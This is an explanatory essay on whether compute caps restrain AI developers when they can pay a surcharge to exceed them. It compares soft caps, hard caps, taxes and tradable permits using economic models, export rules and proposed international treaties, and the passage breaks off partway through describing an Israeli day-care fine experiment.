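# Do compute caps work if developers can pay to exceed them?

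## What a cap with a price above it is, and when it binds

A compute cap limits how much computation a developer may use to train AI models. Developers train their largest models on clusters of thousands of specialised chips, and more computation generally produces a more capable model. This makes computation one of the few inputs to AI that a government could count and ration. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that the computation used in AI training has grown about fourfold a year since 2010.

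A government that caps compute could forbid any use beyond the limit, or it could let developers exceed the limit by paying a higher price for each extra unit. The second kind of cap may not restrain the developers a government would most want to restrain, because they are also the ones best able to pay. How well it restrains them depends on the price, on how much compute they can use before that price applies, and on what extra compute is worth to them. A short formula connects these factors.

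Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP measure the total, whereas FLOP per second measure a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car travels. In an example from Heim and Koessler, an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs at that speed for a week. About 53,000 such chips would need a week to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold used in European law.

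A soft cap lets a developer use a set quantity of compute, the allowance, at the ordinary price and adds a surcharge to each unit above it. A hard cap is a limit that nobody may lawfully exceed at any price. A tax on compute sets no limit, and the developer pays extra from the first unit. Tariff-rate quotas work like soft caps, with a low tariff on imports up to a set quantity and a higher one beyond it. Soft caps on compute are known mainly as proposals, so most of the evidence on how firms respond to them has to come from other industries.

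### Why the thresholds now in law are not caps

Some laws already contain a figure in FLOP that triggers duties for developers but does not cap their compute. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, which places it in the class of models with systemic risk. Its provider must then, in Heim and Koessler's summary, notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity. None of these duties stops the provider from training with ten or a hundred times as much compute.

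The American precedent was of the same kind. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models above 10^26 FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* records that President Trump revoked the order when he took office, and that California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a state bill that also used compute to define the models it covered.

Both works defend compute thresholds only as a filter. Training compute is easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is a crude proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler would therefore use it to pick out models for scrutiny, and would generally use closer evaluation to decide which precautions to take. A cap relies far more heavily on training compute. It would restrict a harmless model and a dangerous one equally if both took the same compute.

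The incentives also differ, because a threshold that triggers duties adds cost at a single point. A developer that crosses 10^25 FLOP takes on the duties, then pays the ordinary price for every further unit of compute. This may persuade a small developer to stop just short of the threshold, but it gives a developer already far beyond it hardly any reason to use less.

The method of counting compute also matters much more once a price is attached. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large main run, and exclude later fine-tuning, partly because fine-tuning usually took around 1 per cent as much compute on the figures they had in 2024. The AI Act's recitals, by contrast, include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. On those figures, the choice makes little difference to a filter, but under a surcharge it would determine what developers pay for and give them a reason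 to move work into any category that isn't counted.

### The price schedule

Let x be the compute that a firm uses over some period, p the ordinary price of a unit, K the allowance and s the surcharge. The firm then pays:

cost = p·x + s·max(0, x − K)

The last term is zero up to the allowance and grows by s with each unit after it. On a graph the cost is a straight line with slope p that bends upward at K to a slope of p + s, so economists call the schedule kinked. With K at zero, the formula describes a tax of s on every unit. As s grows without limit, it approaches a hard cap at K. (A nominally hard cap whose only sanction is a fine in proportion to the excess has the same shape as a soft one, at least for a firm that looks only at costs.)

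How much the firm uses depends on the marginal value of compute, or what one more unit would be worth to it. Assume for now that this value falls as use rises, because the firm does its most promising work first. The firm keeps adding units as long as the next one is worth more than it costs. The outcome then depends on v(K), the marginal value at the kink.

- If v(K) is below p, the firm stops before it reaches the allowance, exactly where it would have stopped with no scheme at all. The cap is slack.
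- If v(K) lies between p and p + s, the firm stops at K. The last unit below the kink was worth its ordinary price, and the next one is not worth the ordinary price plus the surcharge.
- If v(K) is above p + s, the firm goes past K and stops where the marginal value has fallen to p + s. A tax of s on every unit would have led it to the same quantity.

The shadow price of the cap is v(K) − p, the value to the firm of one more unit above the cap minus that unit's ordinary price. A firm that would otherwise exceed K stays at K only if the surcharge is at least as large as the shadow price.

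Whether a regulator can change the firm's compute use through the allowance or the surcharge depends on whether the firm is at K or above it. At K, a slightly larger allowance raises the firm's use by the same amount, and a higher surcharge has no effect. Above K, a higher surcharge reduces use, and a larger allowance doesn't change it. The firm's bill is then (p + s)·x − s·K, where s·K works like a fixed refund because it doesn't depend on how much compute the firm uses. If the regulator adds ten units to the allowance, the firm's use stays the same and its profit rises by ten times s. Until the allowance reaches the firm's actual use, bargaining over its size affects only how much the firm pays.

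The refund could still matter indirectly, because a firm short of cash might spend it on more compute. And if each company gets its own allowance, a corporate group has a reason to split into several companies, so the regulator would need to count the group as one.

The assumption of falling marginal value is more worrying, because it may not hold for compute. A developer that needs a model clearly better than its rival's might gain little from 10 per cent more compute and a great deal from three times as much. It would then compare staying at K with jumping to some much larger quantity, and would jump if the extra compute were worth more to it than p + s per unit on average. A surcharge high enough to deter a small increase above K can therefore fail to keep the firm at K.

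### A worked example

Suppose that the marginal value of compute is A/x, where A is a constant. Each doubling of use halves what the next unit is worth. With no scheme, the firm buys until A/x equals p, so it uses A/p units and spends A on them. (Under this assumption the firm in effect has a fixed budget for compute, whatever the price.)

If the allowance is a quarter of that use, K = A/(4p), and the marginal value at the kink is A/K = 4p. The firm therefore stops at K only if the price above the cap, p + s, is at least four times the ordinary price p, which means a surcharge of at least 3p. Similarly, a firm stops at a cap set at a tenth of its unconstrained use only if the price above the cap is at least ten times the ordinary one.

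With A at 100 and p at 1, the firm would use 100 units without a cap, and the allowance is 25. The table shows what happens as the price of compute above the allowance rises.

| Price above the allowance | Compute used | Surcharge paid | Total paid | Use below 100? | Use within 25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no surcharge) | 100 | 0 | 100 | no | no |
| 2 | 50 | 25 | 75 | yes | no |
| 3 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 50 | yes | no |
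| 4 | 25 | 0 | 25 | yes | yes |
| 10 | 25 | 0 | 25 | yes | yes |

At a price of 2, the firm uses 50 units, which is twice its allowance and half of what it would have used otherwise. If the regulator raised the allowance from 25 to 30, the firm would still use 50 units, but its surcharge bill would fall from 25 to 20. The firm stays within its allowance at a price of 4, and a price of 10 doesn't change its use, so any surcharge above 3 adds only a margin of safety.

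In this example, revenue from the surcharge (shown in the surcharge column) peaks when the price above the allowance is double the ordinary price, and falls to zero once the firm stays within its allowance. A government that relied on that revenue would have a reason to prefer a surcharge too low to keep the firm within its allowance.

The multiple of four also holds only at one moment. If the firm's unconstrained use kept growing fourfold a year, the historical rate that Heim and Koessler report, the same allowance would be a sixteenth of that use a year later, and the price above it would have to be sixteen times the ordinary price. The form A/x is only a convenient choice, and a firm whose demand responds less to price would need a higher surcharge than this.

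### Binding, holding and slowing capabilities

A cap can "work" in several senses, and the table shows two of them. A cap binds if the firm uses less compute than it would without the scheme, and it holds if the firm's use does not exceed it. At a price of 2, the firm in the example uses much less than it would without the scheme but still exceeds the cap, so the cap binds but does not hold. A slack cap holds but does not bind, because the firm would have stayed under the limit anyway.

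To tell whether a cap binds, a regulator needs to estimate how much compute developers would have used without it, because nobody can observe that directly. If no developer exceeded its allowance, that is little evidence that the cap binds, since the allowances may have been generous. Even if every developer paid the surcharge, they may still have used far less compute than they had planned.

Whether a cap slows the growth of AI capabilities is a harder question, because capability depends on more than the number of operations. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements after pre-training, such as fine-tuning, can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that pace, a developer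 capped at a quarter of its former compute would regain its former capability in about a year and a half.

That would still be a slowdown, because without the cap the developer would have had both the better algorithms and the extra compute. The figures are also estimates from the early 2020s, and they describe developers that could experiment freely. If finding better algorithms itself takes a lot of compute, a cap that covers experiments as well as final training runs would slow algorithmic progress too. How much it would do so is an empirical question that can't be answered from the price schedule. A cap can therefore bind and hold perfectly but still delay capabilities by less than one would expect from the cut in compute.

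### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the United States came close to a scheme with a second tier, although it limited chips rather than training runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports, set conditions for exports of advanced AI chips worldwide in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), commonly known as the AI Diffusion Rule.

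Buyers from the United States and 18 allied countries and territories could obtain chips there with few restrictions. Applications for China, Russia and about twenty other destinations faced a presumption of denial. The Bureau set quantities for every other country in total processing performance (TPP), a rating of a chip's speed that the Bureau adds up across chips. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* converts the basic country limit into roughly 50,000 high-end chips. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* converts the quantities for the other routes into Nvidia H100 chips, and the figure of 40,000 below uses the same ratio.

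| Route in the middle group of countries | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of chips | What the buyer or country had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million a year per buyer | 1,700 | Certify that the total stayed within the limit; no licence |
| Country allocation | 790 million per country, cumulative for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 | Obtain a licence, with a presumption of approval |
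| Larger country allocation | Up to 1,580 million per country | 100,000 | Give security assurances, government to government |
| National validated end user | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027, per company in each country | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | Meet security standards and pass a review by several US agencies |

Once a country had used up its allocation, the Bureau of Industry and Security would review further licence applications under a "policy of denial", which made the allocation a hard cap for ordinary buyers. A company could get past the cap by becoming a validated end user. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that chips for a validated company would no longer count against the country's allocation. To qualify, the company had to meet, among other things, FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for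 cloud security, and requirements on its supply chain and staff. The Bureau wanted companies to do this, and wrote in the rule that the default allocations would encourage them to qualify.

This resembles a soft cap in that a buyer could exceed the basic quantity at extra cost. But most of the cost of validation falls once per company or data centre, whereas a surcharge grows with each unit. A buyer of 300,000 chips can therefore spread the expense of a security programme over a hundred times as many chips as a buyer of 3,000. After validation, the company would pay the ordinary price again, up to a second fixed limit set by the Bureau.

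The allowance also belonged to a country. Each firm's purchases left less for other firms there, so firms had a reason to order early that they would not have had with individual allowances. A limit on chips also mostly determines how long a large training run takes. It does not directly limit training compute, since the same chips can run for longer. By Heim and Koessler's arithmetic, even 50,000 of the older A100s would pass 10^25 FLOP in little more than a week at their full rated speed.

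The Bureau also did not aim to slow the frontier as a whole. It set validated companies' allocations about 12 months behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need, and it did not cap what American developers built at home. A US company with the broadest form of validated status could place no more than half of its AI computing power outside the United States.

How buyers would have responded to these limits is unknown, because the government dropped the rule before companies had to comply. The deadline was 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. A year later, GAO found that the rule was still legally in effect, although the department was acting as if it no longer existed. The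 formal rescission took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), and removed both the exception for small orders and the validated route for data centres.

The replacement also contains a quantity, but exceeding it triggers a licence requirement. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the requirement covers chips going to any data centre that gives a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100-class chips.

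A separate measure did bring a price in money into American chip policy. In December 2025, according to JD Supra, President Trump announced that the government would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then opened such exports to case-by-case review. One condition was that a product's total shipments to China and Macau not exceed 50 per cent of its shipments to customers in the United States. The fee applies to every chip, and exporters cannot pay to exceed the 50 per cent limit. The arrangement is therefore a tax up to K and a hard cap at K. Under a soft cap, exporters would have paid no fee on chips within the limit and could have exceeded it by paying a fee on each additional chip.

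## The case for letting developers pay to exceed the cap

The main argument for letting developers pay to exceed a compute cap is that the regulator has to set the cap without knowing what the compute is worth to developers or how much harm it will do. If the cap is too low, developers with valuable uses can still pay to exceed it, and their payments give the regulator some evidence of what the extra compute is worth to them.

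Felipe Calero's June 2026 essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* applies this reasoning to AI. Calero isn't sure that slowing AI down is desirable now or ever will be. He asks which instruments a government should use if it decided to do so, and finds that taxes have several advantages over hard caps. These advantages also apply to a surcharge on developers that exceed their allowance.

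### What a price offers

Calero argues that under a tax, the most valuable AI work continues and less valuable work stops, whereas a cap may divide compute arbitrarily. Suppose two developers have used up their allowances, and another unit of compute is worth 8 to the first and 2 to the second. Under hard caps, both stop. If they can buy more at a price of 4 per unit, the first continues and the second stops, and the regulator doesn't need to know in advance which developer values compute more.

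A surcharge also limits how much the industry loses if the regulator sets the cap too low. The firm in the worked example would use 100 units at the ordinary price of 1. A hard cap of 25 units costs it about 64 in lost profit, and a cap mistakenly set at 5 costs it about 205. With a surcharge of 1 on each unit above the allowance, the firm uses 50 units in both cases. It loses about 44 with an allowance of 25 and about 64 with an allowance of 5, and the extra 20 goes to the government. In general, the firm can't lose more than the surcharge times the gap between its unconstrained use and its allowance, because it could always use as much as it would without a cap and pay the surcharge.

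In exchange, the regulator gives up certainty about how much compute developers will use. Calero concedes that a government would find it very hard to choose a tax rate that prevents all training runs above 10^27 FLOP.

Revenue is a smaller point in his argument. The government could spend it on preparing for the risks that justified the tax.

Calero's last argument is that a limit creates a gap, which he calls an overhang, between what developers are allowed to build and what they could build. The gap widens because chips and algorithms keep improving while the limit holds training back. If the limit then ends, developers can use all the accumulated improvements at once, and progress is faster for a while than it would have been without the limit. He therefore sees little value in a six-month pause. It would probably end before what he calls the critical window, when AI is close enough to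 dangerous capabilities for preparation to be most useful. The pause would add no time inside that window, and could shorten it if the catch-up happened there.

The overhang also makes a limit harder to enforce. Forbidden capabilities become cheaper to reach, so more developers and countries can afford them, and anyone who breaks the limit gains more. A price relieves some of this pressure because developers pay for more compute as it becomes more valuable, and capabilities rise gradually. But these purchases also weaken the restraint over time, as Calero acknowledges.

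This last argument is stronger against a cap that stays fixed than against a cap that developers can't pay to exceed. A hard cap that rises on a schedule would also release pressure, and Calero suggests such caps. A price has the narrower advantage of letting compute use rise without anyone setting a schedule. The overhang may also be smaller than Calero fears. He notes that a restriction lasting several years would reduce demand for chips and so slow hardware improvement, and that an industry already short of chips might build up less of an overhang.

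### Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities

The economist Martin Weitzman worked out when a price does better than a fixed quantity in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). His regulator must commit to one or the other before learning firms' true costs. In pollution policy, the quantity in question is the pollution that firms avoid. For compute, it is the compute that developers forgo. Weitzman's formula is:

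Δ = σ² · (B″ + C″) / (2 · C″²)

- Δ is the expected advantage of a price over a fixed quantity, in money. A price does better if Δ is positive.
- C″ is the slope of marginal cost, or how much more each further unit of forgone compute costs developers than the one before. It equals the rate at which the marginal value of compute falls as they use more.
- B″ is the slope of marginal benefit. The benefit of forgoing compute is the harm avoided, and B″ is normally negative because the first units forgone avoid the worst harm.
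- σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost. It measures how far the true cost curve tends to lie above or below the estimate.

Since B″ is negative, Δ is positive when C″ is larger than the absolute value of B″. A price therefore does better than a fixed quantity when marginal harm is flatter than marginal cost, and worse when it is steeper. A larger error increases the difference between the two instruments but never changes which is better. The formula is exact when both curves are straight lines, and approximate otherwise.

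If compute turns out to be worth more than the regulator expected, developers should ideally use somewhat more of it, up to the point where the harm from another unit equals its value. A fixed limit prevents any increase, while a fixed price per unit allows too large an increase, because developers keep paying the same amount as the harm from each additional unit rises. If that harm rises slowly, the price comes closer to the ideal than the limit does.

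Suppose the value of another unit of compute, net of its ordinary price, falls by 2 with each unit used, and the regulator's estimate of this value is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. Then C″ is 2 and σ² is 100. The table shows the case in which the estimate is 10 too low.

| Rise in marginal harm per unit used | Best increase in use | Increase under a price | Increase under a fixed limit | Δ |
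|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 0 | +18.75 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 5 | 0 | −25 |

The regulator will also be unsure how harmful compute is. This uncertainty favours neither a price nor a limit if errors about harm are unrelated to errors about value, because neither instrument adjusts to news about harm. If the two errors move together, their covariance divided by C″ is also subtracted in the formula, which makes the price look worse. This could well be true of AI. A discovery that made each unit of compute far more productive might also make it far more dangerous, and under a fixed price developers would then buy more compute just when they ought to use less.

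To apply the formula to compute, a regulator would need to estimate both slopes. Calero offers only a rule of thumb that follows similar reasoning. He would tax compute where harm grows smoothly, as with social disruption that people need time to adapt to, and cap it where harm may arrive suddenly, as with catastrophic misuse.

### Why a limit and a price can do better together

Two years after Weitzman, Marc Roberts and Michael Spence showed in *Effluent Charges and Licenses under Uncertainty* (1976) that a regulator can combine a cap on pollution with a price on it. In their scheme, the regulator issues a fixed number of tradable pollution permits. It charges firms a fee for each unit of pollution not covered by a permit and pays them a smaller subsidy for each unused permit. The market price of a permit stays between the subsidy and the fee, because no firm would pay more than the fee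 for a permit or sell one for less than the subsidy.

If cutting pollution costs about what the regulator expected, the number of permits determines total pollution. If it costs far more, firms pay a fee to exceed that total, and if it costs far less, they hand back permits in exchange for a subsidy.

Combining a limit with a fee for exceeding it and a subsidy for staying below it can't do worse than a pure limit or a pure price, because it can be set to act as either. It is a pure limit when the fee is prohibitive and there is no subsidy, and a pure price when the fee equals the subsidy. The combination usually does better because marginal harm rises with pollution. A single price matches marginal harm at only one level of pollution, but a lower price below the limit and a higher one above it match that rise more closely.

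The middle row of the table, where Weitzman's comparison is a tie, shows the gain. Suppose that at the planned level of use the regulator expects both marginal harm and the net value of another unit to be 20. A fixed limit at that level and a uniform tax of 20 each lose 12.5 on average, compared with the best possible use. Now let the regulator keep the limit, charge 25 per unit above it and pay 15 for each unused unit below it. If compute is worth 10 more than expected, developers use 2.5 units more, and if it is worth 10 less, they use 2.5 units fewer. Both are exactly right, so the loss disappears. (It disappears entirely only because the example allows just two possible errors. With a wider range, the mix would reduce the loss.)

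A soft cap on compute would have the fee but not the subsidy. In this example, it would cut the average loss from 12.5 to 6.25. It would correct a cap that is too tight but not one that is too loose.

The theorem assumes that the regulator knows how harm rises with use and sets the fee accordingly. For compute, regulators mostly lack that knowledge. The result gives them a reason to charge for use above a limit, but not a way to calculate the fee.

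### Calero's layered proposal

Roberts and Spence also showed that several kinds of permit with rising fees could follow the harm curve even more closely. Calero's tax has a similar shape, but he adds a hard limit. His scheme applies to each company's annual R&D compute, with a separate rule for single training runs.

| Compute | Rule | Can the developer pay to use more? |
|---|---|---|
| R&D compute up to a size threshold | No tax | Yes, at the ordinary price |
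| R&D compute between the threshold and the annual cap | A tax whose rate rises with use | Yes, at a rising surcharge |
| R&D compute above the annual cap | Forbidden | No |
| A single training run above its own cap | Forbidden | No |

The tax applies below the hard annual cap, so only the lower part of the scheme is a soft cap, with the size threshold as the allowance. Developers cannot pay to exceed the hard cap. A company can raise its cap only by winning approval for a safety case, a structured argument that it can manage the faster growth in capabilities. Calero hopes this would give companies a commercial reason to invest in safety research.

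Calero targets R&D compute because developers make most of their algorithmic progress through experiments, and because final training runs take only about a tenth of the total, so limiting those runs alone would leave the rest unrestricted. The one-tenth figure comes mainly from an estimate for one company in one year, and he warns that the share may change. He adds the separate cap on individual training runs because a company could otherwise put its whole annual R&D allowance into one very large run. That cap also takes effect sooner, since slower algorithmic progress shows up only in the medium to long term. A company would also struggle to disguise a very large training run as something else.

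The tax is convex, which means that each further unit of compute costs more than the last. When compute becomes more valuable, a developer expands less than it would under a flat surcharge, because the price rises as it expands. The hard cap limits a developer for which only a large increase in compute is worthwhile, since such a developer might be willing to pay the tax on the whole increase.

Calero doesn't propose a tax rate or a level for either cap, so it is unclear how strongly the taxed range would restrain developers. He also acknowledges that limits that bind only the leaders would let followers catch up, and that ideas would still spread between companies and through published research.

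The scheme also depends on separating R&D from everything else a company does with its chips. Calero would count any compute that the company controls and whose output benefits its R&D, including failed runs. A regulator could check the company's figure by subtracting inference from the total compute the company owns, though a dishonest company could label R&D as inference. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) describe how companies might log every job, classify it by whether it improves AI capabilities, and publish totals that an independent auditor has verified. They admit that they have no precise definition of capabilities work. They would also measure compute in chip-hours, adjusted for chip quality, whereas Calero prefers FLOP because he thinks chip-hours are easier to game.

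### Letting developers trade permits

In the schemes so far, the government sets the price of exceeding the cap. It could instead fix total compute use, divide it into permits and let developers trade them. A developer that wants more than its allowance must then buy permits from others at the market price. Total use stays the same because the seller gives up each unit the buyer gains, whereas each extra unit bought under a surcharge adds to the total.

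Trading also changes the incentive for firms below their allowance. If a permit sells for b, a firm that uses one more unit gives up the chance to sell a permit for b. It therefore faces a price of p + b from the first unit, so the kink at K disappears.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, model a scheme of this kind. In their model, a company wants to reduce its model's error, which falls as 1/x^k when it uses x FLOP, and it pays a cost of a per FLOP. The constant k describes how quickly error falls with compute. Without permits the company uses

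x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

and with permits that it can buy or sell at a price of b per FLOP it uses

x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)).

The second quantity is smaller whenever b is above zero. If k is 1 and permits cost as much as the compute itself, the company uses about 29 per cent less. Its free allowance doesn't appear in the formula and affects only whether it buys or sells permits. A company with a large enough allowance is better off than without the scheme, because it earns more from selling permits than it loses by using less compute.

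The result follows almost directly from the assumption that permits have a fixed positive price. In a real market, the price would depend on how scarce permits were. If identical companies each held permits for F FLOP and could trade only with one another, each would use F, and the permit price b would settle at k/F^(k+1) − a, which is the shadow price of the limit. If F were as large as the companies' unconstrained use, permits would be worthless and no company would reduce its use.

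Bornstein and Bedi's rule for handing out permits also loosens the limit on total use. Each company's allowance is its own FLOP use multiplied by a benchmark for power per FLOP and an adjustment factor, so a company that uses more can get a larger allowance later. They expect the benchmark to tighten each year as companies become more efficient, but total use can still rise unless the benchmark tightens faster than use grows.

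The paper proposes the scheme only for inference for customers, with the aim of lowering emissions and giving small, efficient companies a new source of income. It raises the concern that a cap on AI development would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research". The paper therefore supports the claim that a permit price reduces compute use, but not the case for training permits.

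The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, includes a stricter version. Its recommended policy, Plan A, is an international deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes the scenario's passage on permits. Countries cap their total production of robots and compute, auction permits to build them, and let companies trade the permits freely. The state pays out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". Growiec and his co-authors treat this as equivalent to a tax on capital combined with a basic income, but harder to evade because companies must buy the permits before they build anything.

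Plan A's permits cover building compute, so they don't by themselves determine how much of it is used for training. Companies also pay for every permit, with no free allowance. As with a soft cap, a company can always pay to expand, here by outbidding the others. The most valuable uses still continue and the state still raises revenue. But unlike a surcharge, the permits don't limit the price if the total is set too low, or relieve the pressure from growing demand, which only raises the price. If the government sold extra permits at a set fee, as in Roberts and Spence's scheme, it would restore both advantages, but the total would no longer be fixed.

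### Compute in different hands

Calero finds permit trading less attractive for compute than for carbon. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever a factory emits it, but a FLOP in a frontier developer's research is likely to carry more risk than a FLOP in a start-up. If the first does 30 units of harm and the second does 1, a trade that moves one FLOP from the start-up to the frontier developer adds 29 units of harm while total compute stays the same.

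The objection is weaker against a surcharge, because the price can vary between developers. Calero's size threshold exempts small companies, his tax rate rises with use, and he leaves inference out of the R&D tax. The largest research programmes would therefore pay the most per unit. A permit scheme could also distinguish between developers if the government kept separate markets for frontier developers and everyone else, or required frontier developers to surrender several permits for each unit they used.

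These adjustments account for differences in size and type of work, but not for differences in precautions between developers that use the same amount of compute for research. Calero's safety cases would help distinguish such developers, but they require a regulator to judge each company, which a uniform price was meant to avoid.

A harder problem arises if the riskiest uses are also the most profitable. Calero excepts this case from his argument, citing software feedback loops, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. A developer that expected such a loop to put it far ahead of its rivals might pay more for compute than anyone else. A price would then direct compute towards the use that the government most wanted to slow.

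## The case for a limit that cannot be bought

The case for a hard cap is strongest if harm arrives suddenly as AI systems become more capable. Suppose every model below some level of capability is harmless and any model above it could cause a catastrophe. A single training run past that level could then be enough to cause the catastrophe, however much compute the other developers had given up.

Suppose ten developers would each train such a model if nothing stopped them, and a surcharge deters each one with a probability of 90 per cent, independently of the others. On average, one dangerous run goes ahead instead of ten. But the chance of at least one is still about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9^10), so the cap will probably be exceeded even though the surcharge deters most of the developers.

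Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make this argument about AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards such systems as a threat to human survival. They compare their draft treaty with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most observers credit that treaty with limiting the number of nuclear powers, even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired the bomb. A superintelligence treaty with the same record would have failed, because they believe a breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once".

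Such a run would also be hard to undo. Scher and colleagues point out that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains models, which takes more intrusive measures. Aguirre adds in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that a developer that has spent heavily on a system will be under great pressure to use it, and that someone may leak or steal it.

A regulator could try to set the surcharge so high that nobody pays it, but it would have to guess the most that any developer would pay. Guessing too low allows somewhat too much compute if harm rises gradually with compute, but it can allow a catastrophe if harm rises suddenly. The developer willing to pay the most may also be the one that expects the largest increase in capability. A surcharge also can't make a company pay in full for a catastrophe when the damage exceeds everything the company owns.

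The argument is weaker if nobody knows where the jump is. Suppose the regulator thinks it lies between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, with an equal chance in each tenfold step. Going from 10^24 to 10^25 then has a one-in-three chance of crossing the jump, and so does going from 10^26 to 10^27, which takes a hundred times as many extra operations. The expected harm from each further operation therefore falls as the run grows. The actual harm still jumps, but the regulator's estimate of it lacks the steep section that would favour a limit under Weitzman's condition.

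Defenders of the argument must also assume that the catastrophe would be so bad that even a modest chance of it outweighs the value of the compute. Scher and colleagues accept this assumption. They note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent, and they set their limit low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. On that assumption, a hard cap is more practical because the regulator can set a low limit without estimating what developers would pay to exceed it.

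### Three proposed limits

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) is an early draft of such a treaty. Aguirre followed in March 2025 and MIRI in November 2025.

| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Reporting or oversight starts at | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | No human-level AI or superintelligence, whatever the compute |
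| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second for running a model |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models; larger chip clusters only at declared sites |

The thousandfold gap between the training limits partly reflects different aims. When Aguirre chose 10^27 FLOP as a starting point, no developer had trained a system with that much compute, so his limit left some room for growth. Scher and colleagues set MIRI's limit slightly below the compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They want to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, and they chose a low figure partly to leave a buffer in case algorithms improve.

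Aguirre's limit on running models restricts how fast an AI system can work. It corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100 chips at their full rated speed, which would take about four months to perform 10^27 operations. He also counts training compute broadly. For example, the total for a small model trained on a large model's output includes the compute that went into the large one.

He would enforce both limits largely through the chips. Large clusters would need regular permission from a remote "governor", a body that receives data on their use and licenses further computation in small amounts. Without a licence, the chips would stop. In his example, the United States first asks companies to halt any run that might exceed the limit, then negotiates an agreement with China and other countries that make advanced chips. An international agency could later lower the limit as algorithms improve, or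 raise it if developers showed that larger systems were safe.

Scher and colleagues rely more on inspectors. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to be at a declared and monitored site. A cluster at that limit would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24, so an unmonitored owner could hardly complete a forbidden run. Before a run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer would hand over its code, data and compute estimate, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The treaty's technical body could pause a run that showed worrying capabilities. If a country broke the rules, the others could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes.

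The draft allows exceptions. The technical body could authorise training above 10^24 FLOP for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. A developer would need to persuade the body that its work was safe. Developers couldn't buy an exception, but they would have a reason to lobby for one.

All of this depends on finding the chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined eight proposals for international agreements, including Aguirre's and MIRI's. They expect governments to be able to track new chips, because so few companies make them, and to control chips at monitored sites. Hidden existing chips get much harder to find as the limit falls. Satellites reliably detect sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. For clusters near MIRI's limit of 16, governments would have to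 rely on sales records, informants and whistleblowers.

A surcharge needs much of the same monitoring as a hard cap, because developers won't pay for compute that the authorities can't see. Calero suggests that caps may still be easier to enforce than taxes, since they apply directly to a physical quantity. A hard cap's advantage over a surcharge is probably small, because inspectors have to show that a run exceeded the limit in either case, and a surcharge only adds the need to work out by how much.

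### The day-care experiment

A price might also change how developers regard the limit. A company that would obey a ban may treat a surcharge as one more cost of doing business and exceed the limit. The best-known evidence for this effect comes from day-care centres in Israel.

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay whenever parents came late. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. They then introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child at six randomly chosen centres for delays of ten minutes or more. The monthly fee was 1,400 shekels, and a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. At the start of week 17 the centres dropped the fine without explanation.

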